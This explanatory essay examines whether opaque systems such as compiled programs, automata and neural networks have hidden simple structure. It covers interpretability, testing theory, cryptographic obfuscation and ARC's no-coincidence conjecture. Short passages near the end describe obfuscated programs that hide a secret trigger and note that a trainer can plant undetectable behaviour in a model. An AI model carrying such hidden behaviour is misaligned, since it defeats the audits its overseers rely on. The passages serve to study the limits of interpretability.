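# Assuming a Hidden Simple Structure When Reverse-Engineering Opaque Systems

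## What the assumption says and why investigators make it

Reverse engineering means finding out how a system works without a usable description of it. Codebreakers do this to ciphers, security engineers to chips and compiled programs, neuroscientists to brains, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, to neural networks. Some of these systems are *black boxes*, which show only their inputs and outputs. Others can be fully inspected but still not understood. Anyone with a neural network's files, for example, can look at every number in them and still not know how the network works. The term *opaque system* covers both kinds. People who study opaque systems often begin with the *simplicity assumption*, the working assumption that the system has a much shorter and more regular description than its surface suggests, and that they can find it.

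Itay Yona, a specialist in software and hardware reverse engineering, recommended this assumption to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who published notes from their call as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. For programs with encrypted parts and code added as a distraction, Yona had no general tips but suggested a mindset: "Assume there is a shortcut. What is that shortcut?" A shortcut here is a way to answer one question without reading the whole program. For example, to find the code in Photoshop that checks serial numbers, an investigator can make the program pause whenever it opens a pop-up window, enter a wrong number to trigger one, and see which functions led to the pause.

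In *Computers can be understood*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, software engineer Nelson Elhage writes that computer systems tend to have a comprehensible core logic, smaller than the complete list of their behaviours, which generates those behaviours or at least organises them. Elhage's example is bash, a program that runs typed commands and has fiddly rules about quotation marks. After years of memorising patterns that happened to work, Elhage read about the phases in which bash expands a command line. There were at least as many facts to remember as before, but they were easier to retain and helped explain unfamiliar cases.

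The claim that a program has a compact core is different from the claim that there is a quick way to reach a particular part of it, such as its serial-number check, and either can be true without the other.

Gwern's essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* takes nearly the opposite view to Elhage's. It describes hacking as a kind of reductionism. A system appears to consist of a few neat parts but really consists of many smaller ones that form a different system, and hackers train themselves to ignore the neat version. A burglar ignores a hotel's doors and locks and sees plasterboard that a knife can cut. The lists and passwords that programmers see are only bits in the machine. Gwern writes that "for the hacker, all complexity is essential," whereas a mathematician looks past accidental complexity to a simpler and truer description.

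Both pictures can be right, because they concern different inputs. The core logic Elhage describes covers a system in ordinary use, and Elhage grants that attackers work outside it. The specification of the C programming language, for instance, doesn't define what happens after a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved stretch of memory), so an attacker has to learn what the compiler and the hardware do. A short description can therefore account for nearly everything a system does and still leave out the part an attacker needs. Anyone who claims that a simpler structure exists should specify the range of inputs it covers and how accurate it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a similar remark by Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision."

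### Existence, findability and identity

The simplicity assumption contains three claims: a simple structure exists (*existence*), investigators can find it with the means at hand (*findability*), and the structure they find is the one the system uses (*identity*).

*Bit Twiddling Hacks*, a collection of programming tricks on a Stanford website, includes a table of 256 numbers that begins 0, 128, 64, 192, 32, 160, 96, 224. One rule generates the whole table, although it looks scrambled. Each entry is its position, counting from 0, written as eight binary digits and read backwards. Position 3, for example, is 00000011, which becomes 11000000, or 192. The rule is also easy to find, because the entries at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 halve from 128 down to 1, and every other nonzero entry is a sum of these.

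The *description length* of a system is the size of the shortest program or rule that reproduces what it does. The table takes 256 bytes written out in full, but *Bit Twiddling Hacks* also gives a 53-character line of code that regenerates it. Very few tables of this size have a rule that short. There are 2^2048 possible tables but fewer than 2^425 lines of 53 characters or less, so in any given programming language at most one table in 2^1623 has such a rule.

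The 53-character line, however, uses arithmetic instead of reading the digits backwards. It multiplies the position by 8,623,620,610, keeps eight particular binary digits of the product, sets the others to zero, and takes the remainder after division by 1,023. For position 1, only one digit survives, worth 2^17. This equals 2^10 × 2^7, and 2^10 leaves a remainder of 1, so the result is 2^7, or 128, as before. The two rules agree on all 256 entries, and so does a third that swaps neighbouring digits, then neighbouring pairs, then the two halves. A device that produces this table might use any of these rules, or it might store the 256 numbers and follow no rule. An investigator who sees only inputs and outputs has therefore shown that a simple rule exists and can be found, but does not know whether the device uses it.

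That gap matters for positions outside the table. Position 256 needs nine binary digits. Reading them backwards gives 1, while the multiplication gives 128. Someone who attributed the wrong rule to the device would predict its output correctly 256 times in a row before making a mistake.

People who hunt for patterns find them in almost anything, so they can wrongly conclude that a hidden structure exists. A *chance comparison* guards against this by checking how often the same structure would appear in a random or untrained system. For example, position 0 in the table holds the number 0, an entry equal to its own position. A random shuffle of 256 numbers has at least one such entry about 63% of the time, so finding one is not a sign of design. But the table has 16 of them, one for each eight-digit string that reads the same in both directions, and a random shuffle has 16 or more about twice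 in a hundred trillion tries.

### Systems that people designed

Investigators of ordinary software have good reason to expect simplicity, because programmers have to write, repair and hand over what they build. A compiled program comes from source code that some person could read. The compiler and the operating system add a lot of irrelevant complexity, so Yona tries to think as the programmer did, in terms of C rather than individual machine instructions.

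Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offered a more general reason, which covers organisms and societies as well as machines. It describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Tempus completes about 44 attempts in a million and Hora completes about nine in ten. Hora must finish 111 assemblies for each watch where Tempus needs one, but he loses about five parts' worth of work at each interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. From these figures, Simon estimated that Tempus needs some 4,000 times as long per watch. He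 did not take the estimate seriously as biology, but he concluded that among possible complex forms, those built from stable sub-units are the ones that have time to evolve.

Such systems tend to be what Simon called *nearly decomposable*. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Simon illustrated this with a building whose well-insulated rooms are each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe the temperatures throughout the building. Near-decomposability therefore shortens the description and lets an investigator study one part at a time.

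Simon's account of problem solving helps explain why some simple structures are easier to find than others. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a blind search takes on average fifty billion billion tries. If a faulty mechanism clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the search takes about 500. The combination is equally short in both cases, and only the feedback on partial success differs. Real systems sometimes give such feedback. Gwern describes Matt Blaze's attack on master-keyed locks, in which each pin accepts either the ordinary cut or the master cut, so an attacker can work out the master key one cut at a time. The attack relies on messy physical details that the neat idea of "a lock that two keys open" leaves out. Yona's advice and Gwern's picture are more compatible than they first appear.

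Simon acknowledged limits to the argument. Nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, and a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. He also suggested a possible selection effect, since complex systems without this layered form may largely escape human observation and understanding. He thought evolution was at least half the explanation for the order people see, and left the rest open. The same selection effect applies to any investigator's record of success, because it includes only the systems the investigator managed to understand.

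According to *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012), those sciences came to accept near-decomposability as fundamental, although the theorists who developed the idea treat it as a matter of degree, on a scale from fully separable systems to fully integrated ones.

### Systems that somebody disguised

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are hard to read. Yona is optimistic about understanding obfuscated programs because the computer still has to run them. If part of the code is encrypted, the machine must decrypt it at some point, and an investigator can read it then.

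This is a strong argument that the information is present somewhere, but it does not show that the information is short or legible. A processor executes instructions one by one and needs no overview of them, so it would run just as well with a table of 256 random numbers as with the table above. The evidence that a disguised program has a simple structure comes from its history, since someone usually wrote a plain version first. That history does not show that an investigator can find the structure. The person who disguised the program was trying to prevent this, so success with ordinary software is poor evidence that an investigator will succeed against deliberate disguise.

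### Systems that learned

Nobody wrote a plain version of a neural network. To see why researchers expect structure there anyway, one needs some vocabulary.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed; a large language model has billions of them. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes afresh for each input. A *neuron* is one unit in a hidden layer, between input and output. It multiplies the activations it receives by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, which yields a single number.

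A *feature* is a concept or property, such as a vertical edge in a picture or a positive tone in a sentence, that the network represents in one neuron or as a pattern over many. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a circuit as a causal claim, which researchers test by *intervention*, meaning they change or switch off the parts and check whether the output changes as predicted.

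*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly so. If few features are active at once, the network can give each its own direction with slight interference. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic produced superposition in toy networks, using data whose true features they knew. Researchers disagree about how much superposition matters in real language models.

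A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model that researchers train to represent a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. It approximates the activations *x* by a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ, where each *d* is a direction, *m* is larger than the number of neurons, and nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) rates the resulting features as far more readable than raw neurons, but notes that the method may split one concept across several features or merge several concepts into one. For the largest models, the list may also need tens or hundreds of millions of entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses the tool has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and combine by addition. Few features are active partly because of the method, so their small number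 is not by itself a discovery about the network.

The main reason to expect structure in a trained network is that its training data have structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility. A pendulum has structure because an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of its movements. Training data reflect regularities in the world, and a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them. A network trained on random data can only memorise. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also cite the widespread belief that training favours simple functions. They list this tendency among the field's open problems because theorists have characterised it precisely only in very specific settings.

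Herbert Simon's watchmaker parable gives less reason to expect modular structure in neural networks. Training starts with all the parts in place and adjusts many weights slightly at each step, rather than assembling the network from pieces that might fall apart, so stable sub-units have no obvious advantage.

The argument from data also doesn't show that a network has a description people can understand. A network that has absorbed the regularities of human language may have a description that is far shorter than its weights but still long enough to fill a library. Parts of it may involve what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but which people cannot grasp. They call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, and in its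 weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider some version of the principle necessary for interpretability to succeed, but they present it as a conjecture and say they offer no arguments for it.

Working researchers mostly proceed as if it held. Simon, Kunin and colleagues describe the field's guiding belief as the view that networks admit a mechanistic description which people can understand and which careful reverse engineering can uncover. Informally, researchers suppose that activations encode internal variables (the features), that successive layers combine these in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms a person can follow at some level. Underneath lie four more specific assumptions:

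- linear representability: features correspond to meaningful directions in the space of activations;
- locality: features and circuits sit in particular subsets of the network's components;
- sparsity: any one feature or circuit is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs;
- compositionality: complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones.

Compositionality closely resembles Herbert Simon's near-decomposability. None of the four properties guarantees a short description, since a network could have all of them and still contain a hundred million features. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues want a mathematical theory of learning to establish where each property holds.

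Philosophers of the field disagree about the identity claim. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that only reproduces the network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They hold that there is a single ideal explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true *decomposition*, or way of writing it as a combination of simpler parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This weakens the identity claim, since a system could have several correct descriptions, but a description can still be wrong. A device that looks up its answers in memory can be correctly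 described as storing 256 numbers or as transistors holding particular charges, but not as multiplying by 8,623,620,610.

### Choosing what to try, and believing it

Yona's advice can be good even where no shortcut exists. Suppose a search for a hidden rule takes three days, has one chance in ten of success, and would save a hundred days of line-by-line reading. The expected saving is ten days of reading, so the three-day search is worth making even though it will usually fail. Yona limits the time lost by setting a deadline for each approach and moving on when it passes.

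The belief can also be true but unhelpful, when the job doesn't require understanding the system. Elhage once needed a web address that would run a little code on Amazon's servers. Copying a tutorial would have taken perhaps half an hour. Elhage insisted on understanding every component first, ended up with thirty pages of documentation open and a server error, and gave up. At other times Elhage spent days isolating a bug in other people's software, then learned that a newer version had already fixed it.

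How much researchers need this belief to be true depends on their goal. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note a recent split in interpretability between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which wants targeted interventions in particular cases. Pragmatic researchers can work with a network that is mostly incompressible, as long as they can find a way to manipulate the part relevant to their task. The ambitious camp needs weak explanatory optimism to be true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider changing direction.

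The assumption that prompted a search is not evidence for the rule the search finds. The rule still has to predict new inputs, do better than a chance baseline and, if investigators claim it is the system's actual mechanism, hold up when they intervene on the parts it names. A failed search is evidence against a simple structure only if the method would probably have found one had it existed. Investigators usually check this with a *known-answer test*, in which they try the method on a system whose workings they already know.

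## What theory allows: limits on testing and on finding structure

Computer scientists and philosophers have proved several theorems about how much anyone can learn about an opaque system. Some apply to investigators who can only test the system from outside, and others to investigators who can read all its code. More recently, researchers have asked whether very surprising behaviour must have a reason.

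### Testing a machine from outside

Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) examines what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone. Moore studied *finite automata*, machines that are always in one of a finite number of *states*. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. The input and the current state alone determine the output and the next state. Moore considered only strictly deterministic machines (quoted in Phillips, *Computability and Probabilistic machines*), so the difficulties below don't come from noise.

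Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine of this kind unless the experimenter knows an upper limit on its number of states. Suppose someone tries 1,000 inputs on a box and every output fits a turnstile. A different machine, with about 2,000 states, could count its inputs, behave like a turnstile for the first 1,000 and jam on the next one. A longer experiment only raises the number of states such a machine needs. Anyone who concludes that the box is a turnstile is relying on the simplicity assumption, because the outputs fit both machines.

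An upper limit on the number of states makes the problem finite. If two machines with at most *n* states each behave differently, their outputs differ on some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs. An experimenter who can reset the machine can therefore identify its behaviour by trying every sequence of that length. With two possible inputs, that means 2^19 (524,288) sequences for ten states and about 550 billion for twenty. Without a reset, the experimenter also needs every state to be reachable from every other, since a wrong input could otherwise trap the machine permanently in a subset of its states.

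Much of this effort comes from not having the diagram. Moore showed that *n*(*n* − 1)/2 inputs, or 45 for ten states, are enough to find which state the machine is in at the end of the experiment if the experimenter has the diagram and no two states behave alike. The figures above are also worst cases. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, investigators can still decipher a large part of the automata for which no general method works.

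Engineers often face an easier task than identification. They have a specification and want to know whether a device conforms to it. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently described a complete test for this, which people who reconstruct network protocols from outside also use. The tester assumes that the device has at most *m* states, while the specification has *n*. Each test starts from a reset and has three parts:

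1. a route that takes the specification to one of its states, usually followed by one further input, so that the tests together cover every transition;
2. any sequence of up to *m* − *n* further inputs;
3. one of a few sequences whose outputs tell the specification's states apart.

The middle part covers states that the device has but the specification lacks. With *k* possible inputs there are 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*m*−*n*) middle parts, so each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly *k*. For a specification with ten states and ten inputs, the method needs at most 909 tests if the device has no extra states, 9,999 if it has one, 100,899 if it has two and about a billion if it has six. A device that passes every test conforms to the specification, provided it has no more than *m* states. The tester can't confirm that limit with these tests and has to get it from elsewhere,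 for instance from the size of the chip's memory.

### A short secret that takes a million tries

A keypad with ten keys opens a door whenever the last six keys pressed match a secret sequence. That sentence and the six secret digits, which hold only about 20 bits of information, describe the keypad completely. As a finite automaton, the keypad has six states, one for each number of correct keys (zero to five) the latest presses have matched.

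Someone who doesn't know the code can only try sequences. Each failed attempt rules out one of a million possible codes and provides no information about the others, so the search takes up to a million attempts, and half a million on average. The lock checks the last six keys after every press, so overlapping the attempts reduces the number of presses, though not the number of codes to rule out. A well-chosen run of 1,000,005 presses contains every code, whereas typing the codes one after another would take six million.

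This is also a small case of the test for extra states. A door that never opens is a machine with one state, and the keypad has five more. To tell the two apart with certainty, a tester has to allow for five extra states and try every six-key sequence. No method can avoid this, because any sequence it skipped might be the code.

The keypad is like Herbert Simon's safe without the clicks. Its description is short, so the existence claim is true, but the findability claim is false for anyone who has time for only a few thousand tries. Adding six digits to the code lengthens the description by only about 20 bits but makes the search a million times longer. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee a short search, even when the investigator knows exactly what form the description takes.

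### Proving simplicity and proving complexity

A short program that reproduces a system proves that the system is simple. The 53-character line in *Bit Twiddling Hacks* is such a proof, no matter how the programmer found it. Proving that a system is complex requires ruling out every shorter program, including programs that run for a very long time before they produce anything.

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on our ability to show that a string of bits has no short program. If a system of axioms is consistent, is strong enough to reason about programs, and has proofs that a computer can check, then there is some number *L* such that nobody can use those axioms to prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than *L* bits.

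The proof of Chaitin's theorem uses a hypothetical program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one that some string needs more than 1,000,000 bits to describe, and then prints that string. Such a program might be 10,000 bits long. If it ever found such a proof, the program itself would be a 10,000-bit description of the string, contradicting the proof. So no such proof exists for any particular string, even though almost every string of, say, two million bits is this complex. Such strings far outnumber the short programs that could print them, just as tables of 256 numbers far outnumber short lines of code.

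A failed search therefore never refutes the existence claim in its general form. However long investigators have looked, there may be a shorter program they haven't tried. They can refute narrower claims. Given a machine's full state diagram, an engineer can compute the smallest automaton with the same behaviour, and so prove that no five-state automaton does the keypad's job. A computer can also run every program of a few bytes for a second each. To make the existence claim testable, its supporters have to limit the program's length and preferably its running time.

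Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved, but there can still be strong evidence that a string has no short program. If a million bits came from coin flips, the same counting argument makes it practically certain that no much shorter program prints them. But this argument depends on knowing how the string was produced, and investigators of opaque systems often do not know that.

### Short programs that nobody can find

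Cryptographers have designed functions whose structure no practical search can find. A *pseudorandom function* is a short program with a secret key. An investigator without the key can choose inputs and see the outputs, but can't efficiently tell those outputs from truly random numbers, except with negligible probability. "Efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

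Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such a function. They start from a generator that stretches a random-looking string of, say, 128 bits into a random-looking one of 256 bits. The function applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the output if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the second input bit to choose again, and so on to the last bit. With 128-bit inputs, this gives 2^128 outputs from one short program and one 128-bit key.

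A black box that computes such a function has a very short description, but no efficient method can find that description or even detect that it exists. The box's outputs would pass every efficient test for randomness, so passing those tests doesn't show that a system lacks a simple rule. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of argument to Moore's machines, proving that if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, no efficient method can learn to predict certain finite automata from random examples.

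The construction requires that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs. As of December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved that they do. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. If one-way functions turned out not to exist, practically all the encryption now in use would be undermined.

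Being able to inspect a system's internals doesn't necessarily help. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites programs so that if two programs have the same length and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. For a very small function, a printed table like the one in *Bit Twiddling Hacks* is enough, because it looks the same whichever rule produced it. Obfuscation extends this to functions whose tables would be far too large to print. It therefore undermines the identity claim too, at least if the question is which method the author originally used.

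Obfuscation can also hide a secret trigger. Suppose a program stores a 256-bit number *y* and runs its 128-bit input through a generator that stretches it to 256 bits. The program outputs 1 if the result equals *y* and 0 otherwise. If the author made *y* by running the generator on a secret input, the program has one trigger. If the author picked *y* at random, almost certainly no input matches, and the program always outputs 0. The generator's outputs look random, so an efficient reader of the plain code can see the comparison but can't tell whether any input satisfies it. Obfuscation hides the comparison too. Once obfuscated, the program that always outputs 0 is indistinguishable from an obfuscated program that was originally the same length but makes no comparison. Because efficient readers can't tell the two kinds of *y* apart, the same is true of the program with a trigger.

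In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that obfuscation can't hide everything. They constructed programs containing a secret that can be recovered from the code, however it is obfuscated, but not from outside testing. Roughly, such a program prints its secret when given any program that behaves as it does, so anyone who has the code can run the program on its own code. The result doesn't rule out indistinguishability obfuscation, which offers a weaker guarantee.

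Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built indistinguishability obfuscation in the early 2020s from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. A later version of their construction assumes that certain problems about elliptic-curve groups are hard, that nobody can efficiently solve large systems of linear equations in which a small share of the equations are wrong, and that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. These assumptions are more specific than the existence of one-way functions, and a large quantum computer would break the first. If any of them fails, this construction fails, but another construction might still work. The known constructions are also far too slow for everyday software. Its makers use cruder obfuscation methods, which analysts often defeat.

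Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a machine-learning model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

All these results depend on someone having designed the system to resist investigation. An ordinary neural network has no such designer. Its training is an efficient search, so it can't learn to predict a well-made pseudorandom function from examples any more than an efficient investigator can. That removes one obstacle, but the structure the network did learn may still be hard to find, because training may reach it through billions of small steps that leave no readable trace.

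### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to state the belief that structure exists in precise mathematical terms. It began with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to circuits.

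A *reversible circuit* is a network of logic gates in which different inputs always lead to different outputs. ARC considers circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. Such a circuit has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs thoroughly, this would be an astonishing accident. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−*n*) of an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

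(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*).

For *n* = 20, about a trillion inputs each have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is about a million, and the probability of none is less than 1 in 10^455,000. ARC's suggested recipe for random circuits of this size (400 layers of 20 gates) allows fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits. If circuits could have property *P* only by luck, we would expect none of these to have it.

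Some circuits do have it, for good reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always some such reason and that a computer can check it. More exactly, there is a single fast program, the *verifier*, that receives a circuit and an *advice string* and meets two conditions:

- for every circuit with property *P*, some advice string makes the verifier accept, and the string's length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit;
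- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The advice acts as the reason. For the bit-flipping circuit, it could simply point out that every wire goes through a NOT gate.

The 99% figure matters because if the verifier had to reject every circuit without property *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this says that whenever a search has no solution, some short certificate proves it. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. With 99%, the verifier may wrongly accept some circuits without *P*, as long as this is rare. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has property *P* with a probability of about 1/*e*, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this form that have *P*. It can do so by accepting every circuit that leaves those bits unchanged, including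 the ones without *P*, since hardly any random circuit has this form.

ARC arrived at this version after others failed. In the first version, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But common kinds of random circuit do that anyway, and a verifier could do well without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems, if random ones behave like random permutations. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) proves a weaker property, that with enough layers, a random reversible circuit's outputs on any fixed, limited number of inputs look nearly random.

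#### Reasons to believe it, and objections

The conjecture rests mainly on Gowers's intuition and the estimate above, but there is also some direct evidence. In a discussion of the conjecture, Eric Neyman of ARC reported experiments with small reversible circuits. When the researchers picked random examples that had property *P*, the reason was obvious at a glance. This is weak support, because a circuit with few gates leaves little room for a reason that is hard to find, and Neyman acknowledged that large circuits might differ. ARC researchers have also proved a similar statement about networks of points and lines, in which the coincidence is an enormous excess of triangles. According to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the proof works for a fairly uninteresting reason, and ARC moved on to circuits as a richer setting.

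Neyman also said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that most truths about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. For example, there may be no reason why a program stops after exactly 100 steps. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, replied that the conjecture doesn't cover such cases. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and about ten will occur by chance. Only coincidences far too unlikely to occur by chance among all the possibilities need a reason, and ARC chose property *P* to be that unlikely. His reply answers the example, but a sceptic can still doubt the general principle. The notes titled *refuting NCP* take the view that it should hold for many roughly compressible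 systems but fail in general.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025, calls the principle the cornerstone of ARC's plans and dubious, though somewhat plausible. The researcher worries more about applying it to trained networks. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and its weights contain no further reason, so that fact has to be accepted as brute. Researchers then need a rule for which facts to accept this way, because otherwise they could also treat a model's good behaviour in tests as a brute fact. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that its researchers now accept brute facts only about the data, not about the computation itself, and that this made their claims bolder and easier to refute.

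Even if true, the conjecture gives only limited support to the simplicity assumption. The advice has to be reasonably short compared with the circuit, but it doesn't have to be much shorter. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC expect that the explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The conjecture also covers only whether the advice exists, not how to find it.

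#### Where it stood in late 2026

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and later turned to a related idea, the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a program's average output over random inputs is to run it on a sample of them. According to the principle, some method that reasons from the program's structure can always do at least as well in the same time, if it receives suitable advice. For example, suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the probabilities to get 10^(−18), while direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see the disaster once. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, puts this principle at the centre of the agenda and admits that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires.

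In this work, ARC addresses separately whether the structure can be found. *Competing with sampling* gives a second version of the principle, in which every training method has a matching explaining method that takes about as long. The explaining method follows the whole training process and builds the explanation as the network develops. If this is right, finding the structure would take about as long as creating it, but only for someone who followed the training as it happened.

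On 4 December 2026 ARC announced that a stronger form of the matching sampling principle is false. The squared error of sampling falls like 1/*t* after *t* runs, so its running total grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. The stronger conjecture was that some structural method always keeps the total finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. Strictly, the counterexample disproves a version about programs that consult a random function. Extending it to ordinary computation may require its own hardness assumption, so the result does not affect the cryptographic assumptions above.

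Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only slight evidence against their deeper conjectures, and it doesn't apply to the matching sampling principle itself. The no-coincidence conjecture appears to remain open. ARC had said that a refutation might lead it to a new research direction, and in December 2026 it was still pursuing the same programme. If beating sampling had always been possible, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for methods that do so, and treated success as a sign that a method had picked up on structure. The counterexample weakened that hope by showing that beating sampling is sometimes impossible.

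### Two arguments about preferring the simpler answer

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defended guessing that a system is simple even when investigators can't prove it, and his defence doesn't assume that the world is simple. He proved that, for a certain kind of question, always choosing the simplest answer that fits the evidence minimises the number of times an investigator may have to change their mind before reaching the truth.

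Suppose a program outputs 0 on all but finitely many inputs, and an investigator works through the endless list of inputs one by one to find out how many exceptions there are. A cautious investigator always answers with the number of exceptions seen so far, so if there are two, the answer starts at zero and changes twice. A bolder investigator answers "one" before seeing any. If no exception turns up for long enough, this investigator has to switch to zero, or would be wrong forever in the case where there are none. The first exception can appear after that switch and the second later still, so the answers go one, zero, one, two, which is three changes. Whatever the true number, an investigator who guesses more exceptions than have been seen risks at least one extra change.

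This is an advantage, but it gives little indication of whether the current answer is true. The cautious investigator says "zero" until the first exception appears, and the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. With the keypad, it could take a million attempts. The guarantee also covers only the worst case, and only people who keep investigating indefinitely. Someone who stops at a deadline, as Itay Yona advises, may stop on a wrong answer. Finally, the argument assumes that wrong answers eventually conflict with some observation.

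That assumption fails in the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann study in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They ask whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, given that people often reason badly. They describe a person by a *reward function* *R*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees the behaviour, or *policy*, π and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) with *p*(*R*) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they let the observer know the entire policy in advance, so no future action can be a surprise.

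Every reward function fits. For any *R* at all, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. One might hope that such odd pairs are complicated and that a preference for short descriptions would exclude them, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that several are about as short as any pair can be:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action scores highest at the moment, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does;
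- a planner that takes whichever action scores lowest, with the same rewards made negative.

The first person wants nothing, the second is perfectly rational, and the third is perfectly self-defeating. Any pair that reproduces the policy needs nearly as much information as the policy itself, and each of these three pairs adds only a few lines of code to the policy. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which a favoured answer takes a single character.

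A related trick works on any pair, including the correct one. If a chess player usually wins, one explanation is that the player wants to win and plans well. Another is that the player wants to lose but reliably picks the moves that serve this aim worst. An assistant that acted on this second explanation would help the player lose. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner turns the first explanation into the second and takes almost no extra code. So even if the sensible explanation were the shortest of all, its opposite would be nearly as short.

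Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture with qualitative support, but the sign reversal doesn't depend on it and is enough to show that simplicity can't separate an agent's goals from the flaws in its reasoning.

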